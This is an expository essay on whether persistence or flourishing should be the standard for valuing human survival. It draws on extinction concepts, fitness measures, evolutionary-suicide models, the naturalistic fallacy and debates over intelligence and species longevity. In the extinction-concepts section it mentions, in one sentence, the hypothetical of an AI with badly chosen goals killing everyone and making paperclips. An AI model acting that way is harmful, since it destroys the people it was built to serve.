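# Persistence and flourishing as criteria for the value of human survival

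## Survival, fitness and flourishing defined

People judge the condition of a species or civilisation by at least two standards: whether it lasts and multiplies, and whether the lives in it go well. The two standards often agree, because hunger and disease shorten lives and also make them worse. When they disagree, the choice of standard determines what counts as progress for humanity and which disasters matter most. Biologists, demographers and philosophers have all written on the subject, but words like "success" and "survival" have different meanings in each discipline.

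According to Audubon, the American bird conservation organisation, horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 400 million years and survived five mass extinctions. In *Human Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) uses a figure of about 300,000 years for *Homo sapiens*. On those figures, horseshoe crabs have lasted more than a thousand times as long as humans, but in what sense are they doing better?

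The two figures measure different things. The human figure is the age of one species, while the crabs' figure is how long a recognisable type of animal has continued along a lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants that may run through many successive species. No single species of horseshoe crab has lived through that whole time.

### What it is that persists

Persistence is the continued existence of something over time, so its meaning depends on what is persisting. An individual persists for a lifetime. A population, the members of a species that live in one place, persists by replacing members who die. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, likens humanity to a forest, where every tree eventually dies and the forest lasts only if new ones grow. A species persists for as long as any of its members live, and a lineage can outlast a species by evolving into another one. A civilisation's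 cities, institutions and learning can collapse even while most of its people's descendants live on. Some writers also include non-human successors, meaning beings that come after humans and carry on something of theirs, whether a new biological species or machines.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) uses a definition of extinction from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity. Under this definition, a population, species or larger group is extinct when all its individuals have died. Because the term applies to populations, a species may go extinct in one bay or across a continent and still exist elsewhere. The definition also allows for "functional" extinction, where some individuals remain but too few to fill their former role.

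For most purposes, the survival of *Homo sapiens* is simple to define. But many philosophers who write that "humanity" should survive do not mean the species.

### What "humanity survives" can mean

The question is fairly new. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, reports that before the 19th century almost no one in the West thought human extinction was possible. Most educated people believed in a Great Chain of Being, a complete order of creatures from which God would let no kind disappear, and Christianity taught that the world would end with eternal life for believers. Georges Cuvier and other naturalists discredited the Great Chain in the early 1800s by showing that species die out.

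Torres has since sorted human extinction into at least six kinds. Three of them matter most for the ambiguity, and Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, a polemical article against transhumanism (the movement to re-engineer human beings by technology), defines them as follows:

- **Terminal extinction**: *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever.
- **Final extinction**: *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, and leaves no successors.
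- **Normative extinction**: humans do have successors, but the successors lack some attribute or capacity that they ought to have.

If genetic engineers create a new species of long-lived "posthumans" within a generation or two, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* later die out, terminal extinction has happened without final extinction. If the successors are instead intelligent machines with no conscious experience, anyone who thinks consciousness is essential will call this normative extinction, and may regard it as no better than leaving no successors. Torres applies the same term to a much-discussed scenario in which an artificial intelligence with badly chosen goals kills everyone and goes on making paperclips. Final extinction has not happened in that scenario, because the system is itself a successor.

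Whether normative extinction has occurred is partly a value judgment, because what goes in the "ought to have" clause depends on the values of whoever applies it. Terminal and final extinction are matters of fact, at least once people agree on what counts as a successor.

Rubén Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, reduces Torres's scheme to a contrast between the end of a species, which he terms phyletic extinction, and the end of whatever properties people think important about it. He illustrates the loss of those properties without the loss of the species with the film *Planet of the Apes* (1968), in which *Homo sapiens* survives but "humanity" has gone. This stretches Torres's definition, since the people in the film are not successors to anyone, but it does show that either the species or what people value about it can outlast the other.

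Finneron-Burns describes several cases in which the species continues. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus robs everyone on Earth of the ability to reason. In a third, every human being lives a wretched life, for example under a repressive world government. She also discusses the philosopher Johann Frick's case of successive generations that don't know earlier ones existed, so each starts from scratch. A dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings implies that humanity survives in every case, but many people would hesitate to say so.

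Writers disagree about how broadly to define "humanity". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its biology. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), would also include any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to. Finneron-Burns uses a narrower definition, which requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By her definition, humanity ends in the virus case and in the world of wretched lives. It also ends if thinking machines replace people, even if the machines do everything that people did.

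Her definition fits what many people care about, but it makes persistence and flourishing harder to compare. If flourishing is part of what humanity is, humanity cannot persist without it, and the two are no longer separate standards. By contrast, one can say that *Homo sapiens*, a lineage or a civilisation persists without saying how well anyone is living.

Because of this ambiguity, as Torres points out, two people can both say that they oppose human extinction but want opposite things. One may hope to preserve *Homo sapiens*, while the other would be glad to see a superior species replace it. They may also object to different aspects of extinction, which Torres separates into Going Extinct, the process with its deaths and suffering, and Being Extinct, the state of there being no more people afterwards. Someone who objects only to the process would not object to an extinction that hurt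 no one and cut no life short.

### Fitness and flourishing

Evolutionary fitness is the expected success of a type of organism in leaving descendants, relative to other types in the same environment. Because fitness is relative, even the fittest type may belong to a shrinking population. The definition also does not refer to how the organisms feel.

Flourishing means lives going well for those who live them. Philosophers call this well-being and disagree about what it consists of. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit set out the division that most still use. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than suffering, and other things matter only through their effect on those. According to desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants or, in many versions, what she would want if she were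 well informed. According to objective-list theories, certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The lists commonly include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and usually pleasure.

A mathematician spends thirty joyless years on a proof, neglects her friends, and dies a week before a colleague confirms that it is correct. A hedonist would count those years as mostly bad for her. A desire theorist would say that her life went well in the respect she cared about most, even though she never found out. An objective-list theorist would have to weigh the achievement against the lost friendships.

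The choice of theory makes little difference to most everyday comparisons, since chronic pain, hunger and bereavement make a life worse on all of them. It matters more for strange futures, such as one with Torres's unconscious machines. A hedonist will say these machines have no well-being, but they might have some on an objective list theory that includes achievement and doesn't require consciousness for it.

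A group, unlike an individual, has no pleasures or pains of its own. People who call a group flourishing may be referring to its members' lives or to some feature of the whole. Members' well-being can be either totaled or averaged, and the two methods can rank populations differently. If ten million people each score 5 on some scale of well-being and twenty million others each score 3, the larger population has the higher total, 60 million against 50 million, but the lower average.

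Some features of humanity as a whole can be even less closely tied to how individuals fare. Finneron-Burns quotes a passage in which Parfit describes people who care less about the sum of happiness than about "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community. Such goods can accumulate without most people contributing to them. She says she will probably never make a scientific discovery and will certainly never sing at the Royal Opera House, yet Ord includes her when he writes of "our potential". She also notes that the good of humanity can conflict with that of individual humans. For example, deep cuts in consumption to limit climate change might lengthen humanity's future but make life worse for the people who consume less.

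William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, uses "flourishing" as a technical term for the value of the future if we survive. In his sense, the term describes a whole future rather than any one person.

### Three questions about doing well

In the question about the horseshoe crabs, "doing better" can mean at least three things. It can refer to what happened to spread or last, which is a question about history and its causes. It can refer to a population's current condition, judged by its numbers, its health or the experience of its members. It can also refer to what is worth having, which measurement alone cannot settle.

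The answer for horseshoe crabs depends on whether we ask about their persistence, their present condition or their value. They have an excellent record of survival, but their present condition is poor. Audubon reports that habitat destruction and overharvesting threaten to wipe them out across much of their range. *Living fossils and conservation values* (2023), a paper from Connecticut College, discusses their decline in Long Island Sound and argues that their being living fossils, or survivors of a very old type, should count in favour of stricter protection. The concept of a living fossil is disputed, and the argument also rests on a premise about what deserves protection, which neither the fossil record nor a count of crabs can establish.

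A custom that spread widely may also have been good for the people who adopted it, and may be worth keeping, but each of these claims needs its own support, even though it is easy to infer one from another. The custom might have spread because conquerors imposed it, or because it led people to have more children but left the parents worse off in some way.

### Value, culture and catastrophe

Something has instrumental value when it leads to something else worth having, as money and medicine do. It has final value when it is worth having for its own sake. Frick, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, adds that a thing's final value does not depend on any use people have for it. A friendship can have both kinds of value, since it may be worth having in itself and also help someone through an illness. Human survival has instrumental value for anyone who wants future human lives to go well, because without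 it there will be no such lives. This does not settle whether survival also has final value.

Cultural evolution is change in what a population knows, believes and does. It requires variation, such as different ways of baking bread or different views on the right age to marry. It also requires social learning, in which people pick up practices from parents, neighbours, teachers or strangers, and some practices must spread more than others. Because people can learn from others besides their parents, a practice may spread through a population within one lifetime, and it can become common even if its followers have fewer children than everyone else.

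An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The wording derives from a 2002 essay by Bostrom, which referred to the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. The definition excludes mass suffering from which humanity could recover, and *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the critical book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar unnecessarily high. The term does not separate persistence from flourishing. Bostrom counts a future in which a small human population ekes out a miserable existence as an existential catastrophe, even though *Homo sapiens* persists. He thinks that if the species instead evolved or re-engineered itself into something else, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what humans became.

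## What evolutionary fitness measures

Fitness compares types of organism that share an environment. Biologists write the comparison as a formula, which is simplest for organisms that reproduce without sex, because their offspring are the same type as the parent. If a type makes up a fraction p of this generation, its expected fraction of the next generation is

p′ = p × w / w̄

where w is the fitness of the type and w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. Suppose half of a population of aphids leave 3 surviving offspring each and the other half leave 2. The average is 2.5, so the first type's share rises from 50% to 60%.

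Now suppose the two types leave only 0.3 and 0.2 surviving offspring each. The first type's share still rises to 60%, but the population has lost three quarters of its members. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard models of relative fitness fix population size from outside, so the modelled population never shrinks, however few surviving offspring its members leave. The paper adds that biologists cannot compare relative fitness across populations. A horseshoe crab has no fitness relative to a human being, so relative fitness cannot show which of the two is doing better.

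Absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring of an organism of a given type, shows whether that type is currently increasing. But no type keeps a high absolute fitness for long, because population growth leads to crowding, which lowers fitness again.

### The charge of circularity

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and opponents of Darwin's theory have long complained that the phrase is empty. If the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that leave the most offspring, the phrase means only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring, which no observation could contradict. Some biologists gave grounds for this complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* notes that C. H. Waddington wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those most effective in leaving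 gametes (sex cells) to the next generation.

Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, argued that fitness is a propensity, meaning a tendency that an organism has because of its traits and its environment. Fragility is also a propensity, because a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Mills and Beatty discussed a pair of identical twins, one of whom is killed by lightning while the other lives to have children. The twins had the same traits and the same environment, so they were equally fit. If fitness were defined as the number of offspring, the survivor would be fitter only because lightning killed the other twin.

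If fitness is a propensity, the claim that fitter organisms usually leave more offspring links a tendency to its normal effect, as "fragile things usually break when dropped" does. A fitter type can even die out more often than it spreads. Smith and colleagues describe a calculation by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane about a single new mutant in a population of constant size. If the mutant can expect 1.05 surviving offspring when everyone else can expect 1, its line has only about a 10% chance of becoming established. Otherwise, bad luck in the early generations wipes it out.

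Defining fitness as a propensity answers the charge of circularity but leaves open how to measure that propensity. An early proposal was that one organism is fitter than another if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring. But a bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may lose them all, while a neighbour with a smaller brood raises every one. Counting only surviving offspring solves this problem but doesn't account for variation between good and bad years.

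### Why the average can mislead

Suppose that type A multiplies by 1.1 every year, while type B multiplies by 2.0 in good years and by 0.5 in bad years, and good and bad years alternate. Because growth compounds, total growth is the product of the yearly multipliers. Over two years, A grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, while B returns to its original size, since 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0. The geometric mean, the steady yearly multiplier that would give the same result, is 1.1 for A and 1.0 for B, even though B has the higher arithmetic mean (1.25, compared with 1.1 for A).

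Starting from 1,000 of each type, after twenty years there are about 6,727 of type A and still 1,000 of type B, so A makes up 87% of the total. But if the first year is a good one, B is ahead after every good year through year seven, when it leads by 2,000 to 1,949, and a biologist who stopped counting then would conclude that B was doing better.

The long-run result is the same if good and bad years come at random with equal probability. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, state the general rule. A type's multiplier in each kind of year is raised to the power of that kind of year's probability, and the results are multiplied together. The type with the highest product eventually dominates. The rule holds for very large populations without crowding. In small populations chance can decide the outcome, and even in large ones the type that eventually dominates may spend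 a long time close to zero.

Variation in the number of offspring also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares an organism that always has exactly one offspring with another that has an equal chance of having none or two, and so also averages one. The first organism's line continues indefinitely if its descendants do the same, but the second's will almost certainly die out eventually. Brandon tried to allow for such cases by subtracting a penalty for variance from the expected number of offspring, but he conceded that biologists would have to work out the penalty afresh for each case. In 2013 Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a more general definition, based on the long-run growth of all the lines of descent that an organism might have, weighted by their probabilities. It ranks the first organism above the second, as it should. However, it gives a fitness of zero to any organism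 whose descendants are all certain to die out eventually, whether that takes a century or a billion years.

Autzen and Okasha conclude that no measure of fitness is universally correct, because the right one depends on the question and the model's assumptions. Whether a type will take over, for example, is a different question from whether it will last.

### Fitness as persistence

Some biologists and philosophers have tried to define fitness by long-term persistence. In 1953 the geneticist John Thoday proposed that fitness is the probability of leaving descendants after a very long time, and suggested 100 million years. By this definition, a type that thrives today but cannot adapt to change has low fitness. However, nobody can estimate such a probability. The choice of 100 million years is also arbitrary, and a different period might reverse which of two types counts as fitter.

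In 1984, William Cooper proposed measuring fitness by expected time to extinction, which removes the need for a cut-off date and still gives lower fitness to types whose numbers fluctuate dangerously. But in a model without crowding, any line with some chance of lasting forever, however small, has an infinite expected time to extinction. The measure therefore gives the same value to a slightly favoured type and a greatly favoured one.

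In *The Two Faces of Fitness* (2001), the philosopher Elliott Sober raised a broader objection to both proposals, arguing that the long term is made up of successive short terms. To explain why a type of moth spread during the last century, a biologist needs to know about births and deaths in that century, not whether the moth's descendants will be around in ten million years.

Sober's objection is convincing if fitness is meant to explain which types spread. Persistence is no less important as a separate quantity, and fitness and persistence can favour different behaviour. Smith and colleagues simulated annual plants in an environment where drought in 5% of years stopped every germinating seed from reproducing. Dormant seeds could wait for a better year. For plants arriving on empty ground, the long-run growth rate was highest when about 80% of seeds germinated each year, but the chance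 of lasting at least 20 generations was highest at a much lower germination rate.

Frédéric Bouchard, a philosopher of biology, has developed the persistence view furthest. He argues that one lineage is fitter than another if it has a higher propensity to persist for a stated length of time, and that reproduction is only one way of persisting, though a very effective one. This definition helps with living things whose offspring are hard to count. A grove of quaking aspen can be a single genetic individual with thousands of trunks, and it isn't obvious whether a new trunk is a birth or just growth. Some termites farm a fungus in their colonies, and since the partners belong to different species, counting copies of one species' genes misses part of what is evolving.

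W. Ford Doolittle, a biochemist, applied a similar idea to the whole biosphere in 2014. There is only one biosphere, so it cannot out-reproduce its rivals. Doolittle argued that selection does not need reproduction, because things with traits that help them survive will be over-represented among the survivors. The usual objection is that selection without reproduction only removes what is fragile, whereas reproduction also makes many copies of each improvement, and further improvements can arise in any copy. Doolittle replied that whatever survives longer has more time to acquire further protective traits. This is true, but it seems a much slower way to build anything complicated. Bouchard's definition also leaves the length of time open, so anyone applying it still has to choose a time horizon.

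Probability theory shows why reproduction helps with persistence. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) points out that a constant yearly risk, however small, makes the chance of surviving forever zero. Something with a 99% chance of surviving each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. Making more copies can raise the chance of surviving forever above zero. Suppose each copy has only an even chance of surviving the year, but its keepers replace every lost copy and add one more each year. The chance that at least one copy always survives is then about 29%. This works only if the copies fail independently. A constant yearly chance of a disaster that destroys them all, such as a giant comet, brings the long-run probability back to zero. Eubanks contrasts life on Earth, which relies on many varied copies, with a civilisation or any other single thing that cannot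 copy itself and so has to get steadily better at predicting dangers.

### When selection drives a population extinct

A trait can spread because its bearers out-reproduce the rest of the population, and then drive that population extinct. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. *Evolutionary suicide* (2005), a review of the theory, offers it as an alternative to the usual explanation of extinctions, which is that the species failed to adapt to a changed environment.

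Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, describe a model simple enough to work through with a calculator. If x is the density of the population, in arbitrary units, the density in the next generation is

x′ = s × x² × e^(−x)

Each individual leaves s × x × e^(−x) descendants on average. The factor x represents the difficulty of finding a mate when the population is sparse, and e^(−x) represents crowding. The growth rate, s, is the trait that evolves.

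At low density, mates are so hard to find that the population cannot replace itself, so it dies out below a threshold density. Above the threshold it can grow. Suppose a mutant appears whose growth rate, s, is 10% higher than everyone else's. Mate-finding and crowding affect both types equally, so the mutant leaves 10% more descendants at any density. The mutant type therefore spreads, then a faster-growing one replaces it, and s keeps rising.

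Starting from a density of 2, the formula gives these results for three values of s:

| Growth rate s | Extinction threshold | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 2.71 | 2.45 | 2.59 | 2.51 | 2.56 |
| 18 | 0.06 | 9.74 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 13.53 | 0.006 | 0.0009 | 0.00002 | under 0.00001 |

With s at 5, the population settles near 2.5. At 18 it overshoots and crowding causes a crash, but the crash stops just above the threshold and the population recovers. At 25 the overshoot is larger and the population crashes below the threshold, where the survivors are too scattered to find mates. Parvinen and Dieckmann put the tipping point at about 19.63. Beyond it the population may fluctuate for a while, but eventually a crash takes it below the threshold. At no stage would a slower breeder have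 had more descendants than its faster neighbours, so selection never favours slower breeding.

Most models of evolutionary suicide involve a more familiar conflict, in which individuals gain by damaging something they all need. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* describes a typical case. Soil microbes release an enzyme that breaks down organic matter, and any microbe nearby can absorb the products. A mutant that makes less of the enzyme saves resources and still shares the food, so in a large, well-mixed population it always spreads. Enzyme production falls until there is too little food to sustain the population.

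The damage can also come through predators. Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, re-examine a 1994 model in which prey can avoid predators by spending less time looking for food. When prey are plentiful, most predators are busy eating what they have already caught, so each prey animal is fairly safe. As the prey become more timid, they are harder to catch, so more predators are out hunting. This increases the danger to each animal, which favours even more timidity. Meanwhile, the prey eat less and have fewer young, and eventually their numbers collapse. The collapse depends on the predators having something else to eat. If they live only on this prey, they starve as it becomes scarce, and evolutionary suicide cannot happen in the model.

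Kokko and Brooks (2003) argue in *Sexy to die for?* that evolution is unlikely to drive a species extinct in an environment without random fluctuations, unless the harm from a trait falls on individuals other than its bearer. The growth-rate model fits this exception because the crowding that fast breeders cause affects everybody. Parvinen and Dieckmann note that extinction could be prevented if growing fast also harmed the individual that does it, and that fossils are seldom enough to tell whether a species died out this way or from some other cause. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of evolution above the species level, lists large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as traits that may benefit individuals while making their species more likely to die out.

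There is better experimental evidence for a related process. *Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution* (2018) reports that soil microbes in the laboratory can change the acidity of their surroundings quickly enough to kill off their own populations. Biologists call this ecological suicide, and it doesn't require one type to replace another. The models are therefore stronger evidence that fitness and persistence can conflict than that they often do. But because they can conflict, the fact that selection favours a trait doesn't guarantee that the trait will help the population last.

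### From fitness to value

The claim that something is good goes further than the claim that selection favours it. Spencer came close to inferring the first from the second. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he ranked conduct by how evolved it was, and he thought the most evolved conduct produced the greatest quantity of life, in oneself, one's children and other people. But he also believed that life is worth having only if it contains more pleasure than pain. He reconciled these views by arguing that animals which enjoyed what harmed them would have died out, so pleasure and survival must broadly coincide.

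Pleasure and pain roughly match what helps or harms an organism's fitness, since eating is pleasant and injury is painful. But selection can also favour fear, jealousy and chronic hunger if they lead to more offspring. If pleasure is what makes life worth living, the fact that conduct is more evolved is at best an unreliable sign that it is good.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, one of Darwin's strongest defenders, rejected the inference in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He thought people were misled because "fittest" sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest organisms might be lichens and microscopic algae. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too, so having evolved gives no reason to prefer either. In his view, moral progress depends on resisting the struggle for existence and trying to fit as many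 people as possible to survive.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore gave the name "naturalistic fallacy" to the attempt to define good as some natural property, such as being pleasant or more evolved. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people who understand both terms can still wonder whether more evolved conduct is good, so the terms do not mean the same thing. Moore found Spencer too confused to say definitely that he had committed the fallacy, since Spencer sometimes seemed to treat evolution as what goodness consists in and sometimes only as a guide to pleasure.

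Moore's argument is weaker than its reputation suggests. Later philosophers replied that two terms can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning, as "water" and "H₂O" do. The argument also doesn't apply to people who say that the survival of a lineage is one of the things worth wanting but don't define "good". David Hume's 18th-century point that a conclusion about what ought to be needs at least one premise about what ought to be is more relevant to them. They may value survival, but they have to defend that value with more than facts.

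In *On Human Nature* (1978), the biologist E. O. Wilson proposed that the survival of human genes, as a common pool across the generations, is a cardinal value. He reasoned that each person is a temporary combination of genes. Half of a parent's genes go to each child, a quarter to each grandchild, and within a few centuries any individual's contribution has dissolved into the pool. Wilson thought that people who understood this would see the limits of caring only about themselves and their families.

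Peter Singer replied in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that the biological facts do not show that the gene pool's survival is valuable in itself. Someone who learns that their genes will soon be scattered through the population may conclude that they should care about the whole pool, or that genes were never worth caring about. Nothing in genetics favours the first conclusion. Singer's reply seems right, and it applies equally to anyone who tries to derive value from fitness. A couple who choose to have no children leave no direct descendants, but this is no evidence that their lives went badly or that they did anything wrong. The gene pool's survival would still have value as a means to future good lives.

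Singer agreed with Wilson that biology can contribute to ethics in other ways. It can show the consequences of our actions. For example, models of evolutionary suicide help to identify traits and customs that spread by using up what everyone depends on, and anyone who already wants a population to last has reason to worry about these. Biology can also weaken confidence in a moral belief by explaining why people would hold it whether or not it were true. If selection gave people a strong preference for their own relatives, the strength of that preference is poor evidence that relatives matter more. The same doubt applies to the feeling that one's own lineage must go on, although an evolutionary origin does not show that the belief is false. Finally, people's evolved needs and dispositions affect which ways of life they can sustain and how much they would suffer under others. An ethical argument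 can use these facts once it has a premise about what is worth having.

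## How long a species lasts as a measure of success

Some writers treat long survival as the mark of a successful species. By that standard, human intelligence looks unimpressive. Humans have existed for far less time than horseshoe crabs and have already built weapons that might destroy humanity.

### Mayr, Sagan and the "lethal mutation"

In 1995 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan argued in a newsletter about whether to search for radio signals from other civilisations. Mayr thought the search was hopeless. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, he lists eight conditions for its success and judges six improbable, above all the evolution of high intelligence. He estimates that perhaps 50 billion species have lived on Earth, of which only one founded a civilisation. Eyes evolved independently scores of times, as expected of a trait that selection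 favours, but high intelligence evolved once. He suggests that selection may not favour high intelligence, since millions of other species "get along fine" without it, or that high intelligence may be extraordinarily difficult to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy.

Sagan replied that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid. Mayr answered that life on Earth refutes this, because bacteria, fungi and plants never became smart. Sagan then pointed out that bacteria are our ancestors, so some of their descendants did become smart. He also objected to Mayr's statistics, noting that Earth produced a technological species with about 5 billion years of possible evolution still to come. If we can generalise from Earth, planets like it should usually produce such a species. Otherwise, we cannot use the figure of one species in 50 billion to draw conclusions about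 other planets either.

Mayr's argument is about how rarely intelligence evolves, not whether it harms the species that has it. No other living animal has an elephant's trunk, but that isn't evidence that trunks are bad for elephants.

Even so, people now often cite Mayr for the stronger claim. In *Prospects for Survival*, the linguist Noam Chomsky writes that humans seem bent on confirming a "grim thesis" of Mayr's, which Chomsky elsewhere states as "intelligence is a lethal mutation". Heinberg (2025), in *Are We Too Smart for Our Own Good?*, reports this as Mayr's own conclusion. But the phrase appears in neither the opening statements nor the rejoinders of the debate. In a passage quoted by Jensen in *The Divine Right of Machines*, Chomsky explains that biological success is essentially a matter of numbers, so that bacteria and beetles do well and mammals do badly. Mayr doesn't compare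 numbers of individuals in the debate. He comes closest to the "lethal" claim when he remarks that civilisations are inevitably short-lived, but he means civilisations like those of Sumer and the Maya, which ended without humans going extinct.

Chomsky says that we have perhaps "outlived our allotted time on earth". Mayr assumes an average species lifespan of 100,000 years only to estimate how many species have ever lived, and he says that lifespans vary enormously.

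### Klotz's argument from duration

A much fuller case appeared in August 2026. David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, asks whether general intelligence, meaning the flexible ability to solve problems of many kinds, has proved its worth as a way of surviving. He accepts that it has made humans powerful. Their numbers have grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion, and they live in deserts, forests and tundra. But he thinks that evolutionary success has to be judged over millions of years, and he makes five claims about that longer record:

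- Persistence is a fair standard, because it applies to every kind of organism and doesn't favour clever ones.
- The lineages that have lasted longest have no general intelligence.
- Mass extinctions did not spare the more intelligent animals.
- Mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction.
- General intelligence is the only survival strategy that threatens the existence of the species that has it.

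Klotz concludes that the survival value of general intelligence is unproven and might be negative. The claim about fairness is partly about values, so it is easier to assess after the four claims about biology.

### Comparing lineages with species

The table compares Klotz's figures for long-lived groups with figures for humans and their extinct relatives, most of which come from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019).

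| Group | What the figure describes | Duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria | A lineage | 2.7–3.5 billion |
| Nautiloids | A lineage | About 500 million |
| Horseshoe crabs | A lineage | Over 450 million |
| Sharks | A lineage | Over 400 million |
| Crocodilians | A lineage | About 250 million |
| *Homo* | A genus | About 2 million |
| *Homo erectus* | A species | Over 1.7 million |
| *Homo habilis* | A species | About 700,000 |
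| *Homo sapiens* | A species that is still alive | About 300,000 |

Klotz calls his measure "species persistence", but he too compares whole lineages with a single species. If we trace lineages for both, humans have lasted as long as horseshoe crabs. Every living thing descends from the first cells, as Sagan reminded Mayr, and our ancestors survived every mass extinction that the crabs' ancestors did. The crabs differ from us in how little their bodies have changed, but as Klotz points out, that doesn't mean they stopped evolving.

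Our species is about 300,000 years old, which is unremarkable compared with other species. Fossil estimates collected by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues include rates of 1.8 and 0.4 extinctions per million species-years for mammals, which imply average lifespans of roughly 560,000 and 2.5 million years. The median lifespan for species of hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Large mammals may be a better comparison for us. *Reproductive Biology and Its Impact on Body Size* reports a fossil study by Liow and colleagues in which large mammal species lasted for less time than small ones, but 300,000 years is still not old for a species like ours.

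These are also the lifespans of extinct species, whereas *Homo sapiens* is still alive. A ten-year-old has lived for less time than her grandmother did, but that doesn't make her short-lived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that in many groups of organisms, the risk of extinction seems to stay roughly constant over time. If that holds for humans, our species has no set lifespan, and its expected remaining life is the same at any age.

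Klotz could reply that he is comparing ways of life. The horseshoe crab's has lasted 450 million years, and nobody has shown that general intelligence can last that long. But nobody could have shown this yet for any recent way of life, including those that will last a very long time.

The long-lived groups are also a selected sample. Over 99% of all species are extinct, so anyone who looks for the oldest surviving lineages will find exceptions. Suppose a thousand unintelligent species have an average lifespan of one million years, and intelligence doubles the expected lifespan of one other species. If each species' risk of extinction is constant over time, the intelligent species has only about a 3% chance of outlasting all the others, because at least one of the thousand will probably survive much longer than average by chance.

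Klotz acknowledges this survivorship bias and replies that some unintelligent lineages have lasted extraordinarily long, while no intelligent one has. But only one intelligent lineage has existed, and it is recent, so we would see the same thing whether intelligence helped or harmed survival. The record does support his weaker claim that a lineage does not need general intelligence to last.

### Who survived the mass extinctions

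Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. If intelligence helps a species through a catastrophe, cleverer animals should have survived more often. He reports that about 76% of species died out after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and burrow or live in water. The surviving mammals had modest brains, and larger brains evolved later, as mammals moved into places the dinosaurs had left empty. In the still worse extinction of 252 million years ago, which killed about 81% of marine species, small and unspecialised animals again did best. Across mass extinctions, a wide geographic range was the most consistent predictor of survival. Klotz notes that intelligence doesn't appear as a factor in any of these analyses.

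A factor can be missing from an analysis because it made no difference or because nobody could measure it. Much of the evidence on mass extinctions comes from the shells of sea creatures, which preserve nothing about cognition. More importantly, no animal alive at the time had general intelligence in Klotz's sense. We can't infer from the fate of large marine reptiles how a species that can store grain and build shelters would cope with several years of darkness. Klotz accepts this point but replies that nobody has tested such a species either.

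Humans have some of the traits that helped past species survive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our large geographic range, large population and varied diet lower our risk of extinction, although our large bodies and long generations may raise it. Klotz attributes the human range to intelligence, which allowed people to make clothes and shelters for climates their bodies did not suit. Intelligence may therefore have given humans a wide range, the trait that best predicted survival in the past.

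### Larger brains and extinction risk

For direct evidence that intelligence has a disadvantage, Klotz relies on *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016). The study compared 474 living mammal species, scoring each from 0 (least concern) to 4 (critically endangered) based on the Red List, the international register of threatened species. It allowed for body size and how closely the species were related, then used path analysis, a statistical method that separates a trait's direct link with an outcome from links through other traits.

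Mammals with larger brains for their size had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and species with those traits were more likely to be threatened. A slow-breeding species takes longer to replace the animals it loses. Brain size had no direct link with risk across mammals as a whole, but among primates a larger brain was directly linked to greater risk. Slow breeding was also linked to greater risk among 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. The link was not significant among 40 species facing habitat loss without exploitation, but only 11 of those were in the threatened categories, so the test was weak.

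These results describe present conditions, in which people cause many of the threats. Slow breeding is a serious handicap for gorillas when hunters kill them faster than they can reproduce. The results don't show that large brains shorten the lives of species over the millions of years that Klotz wants to consider, and Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues contrast the present burden with the past.

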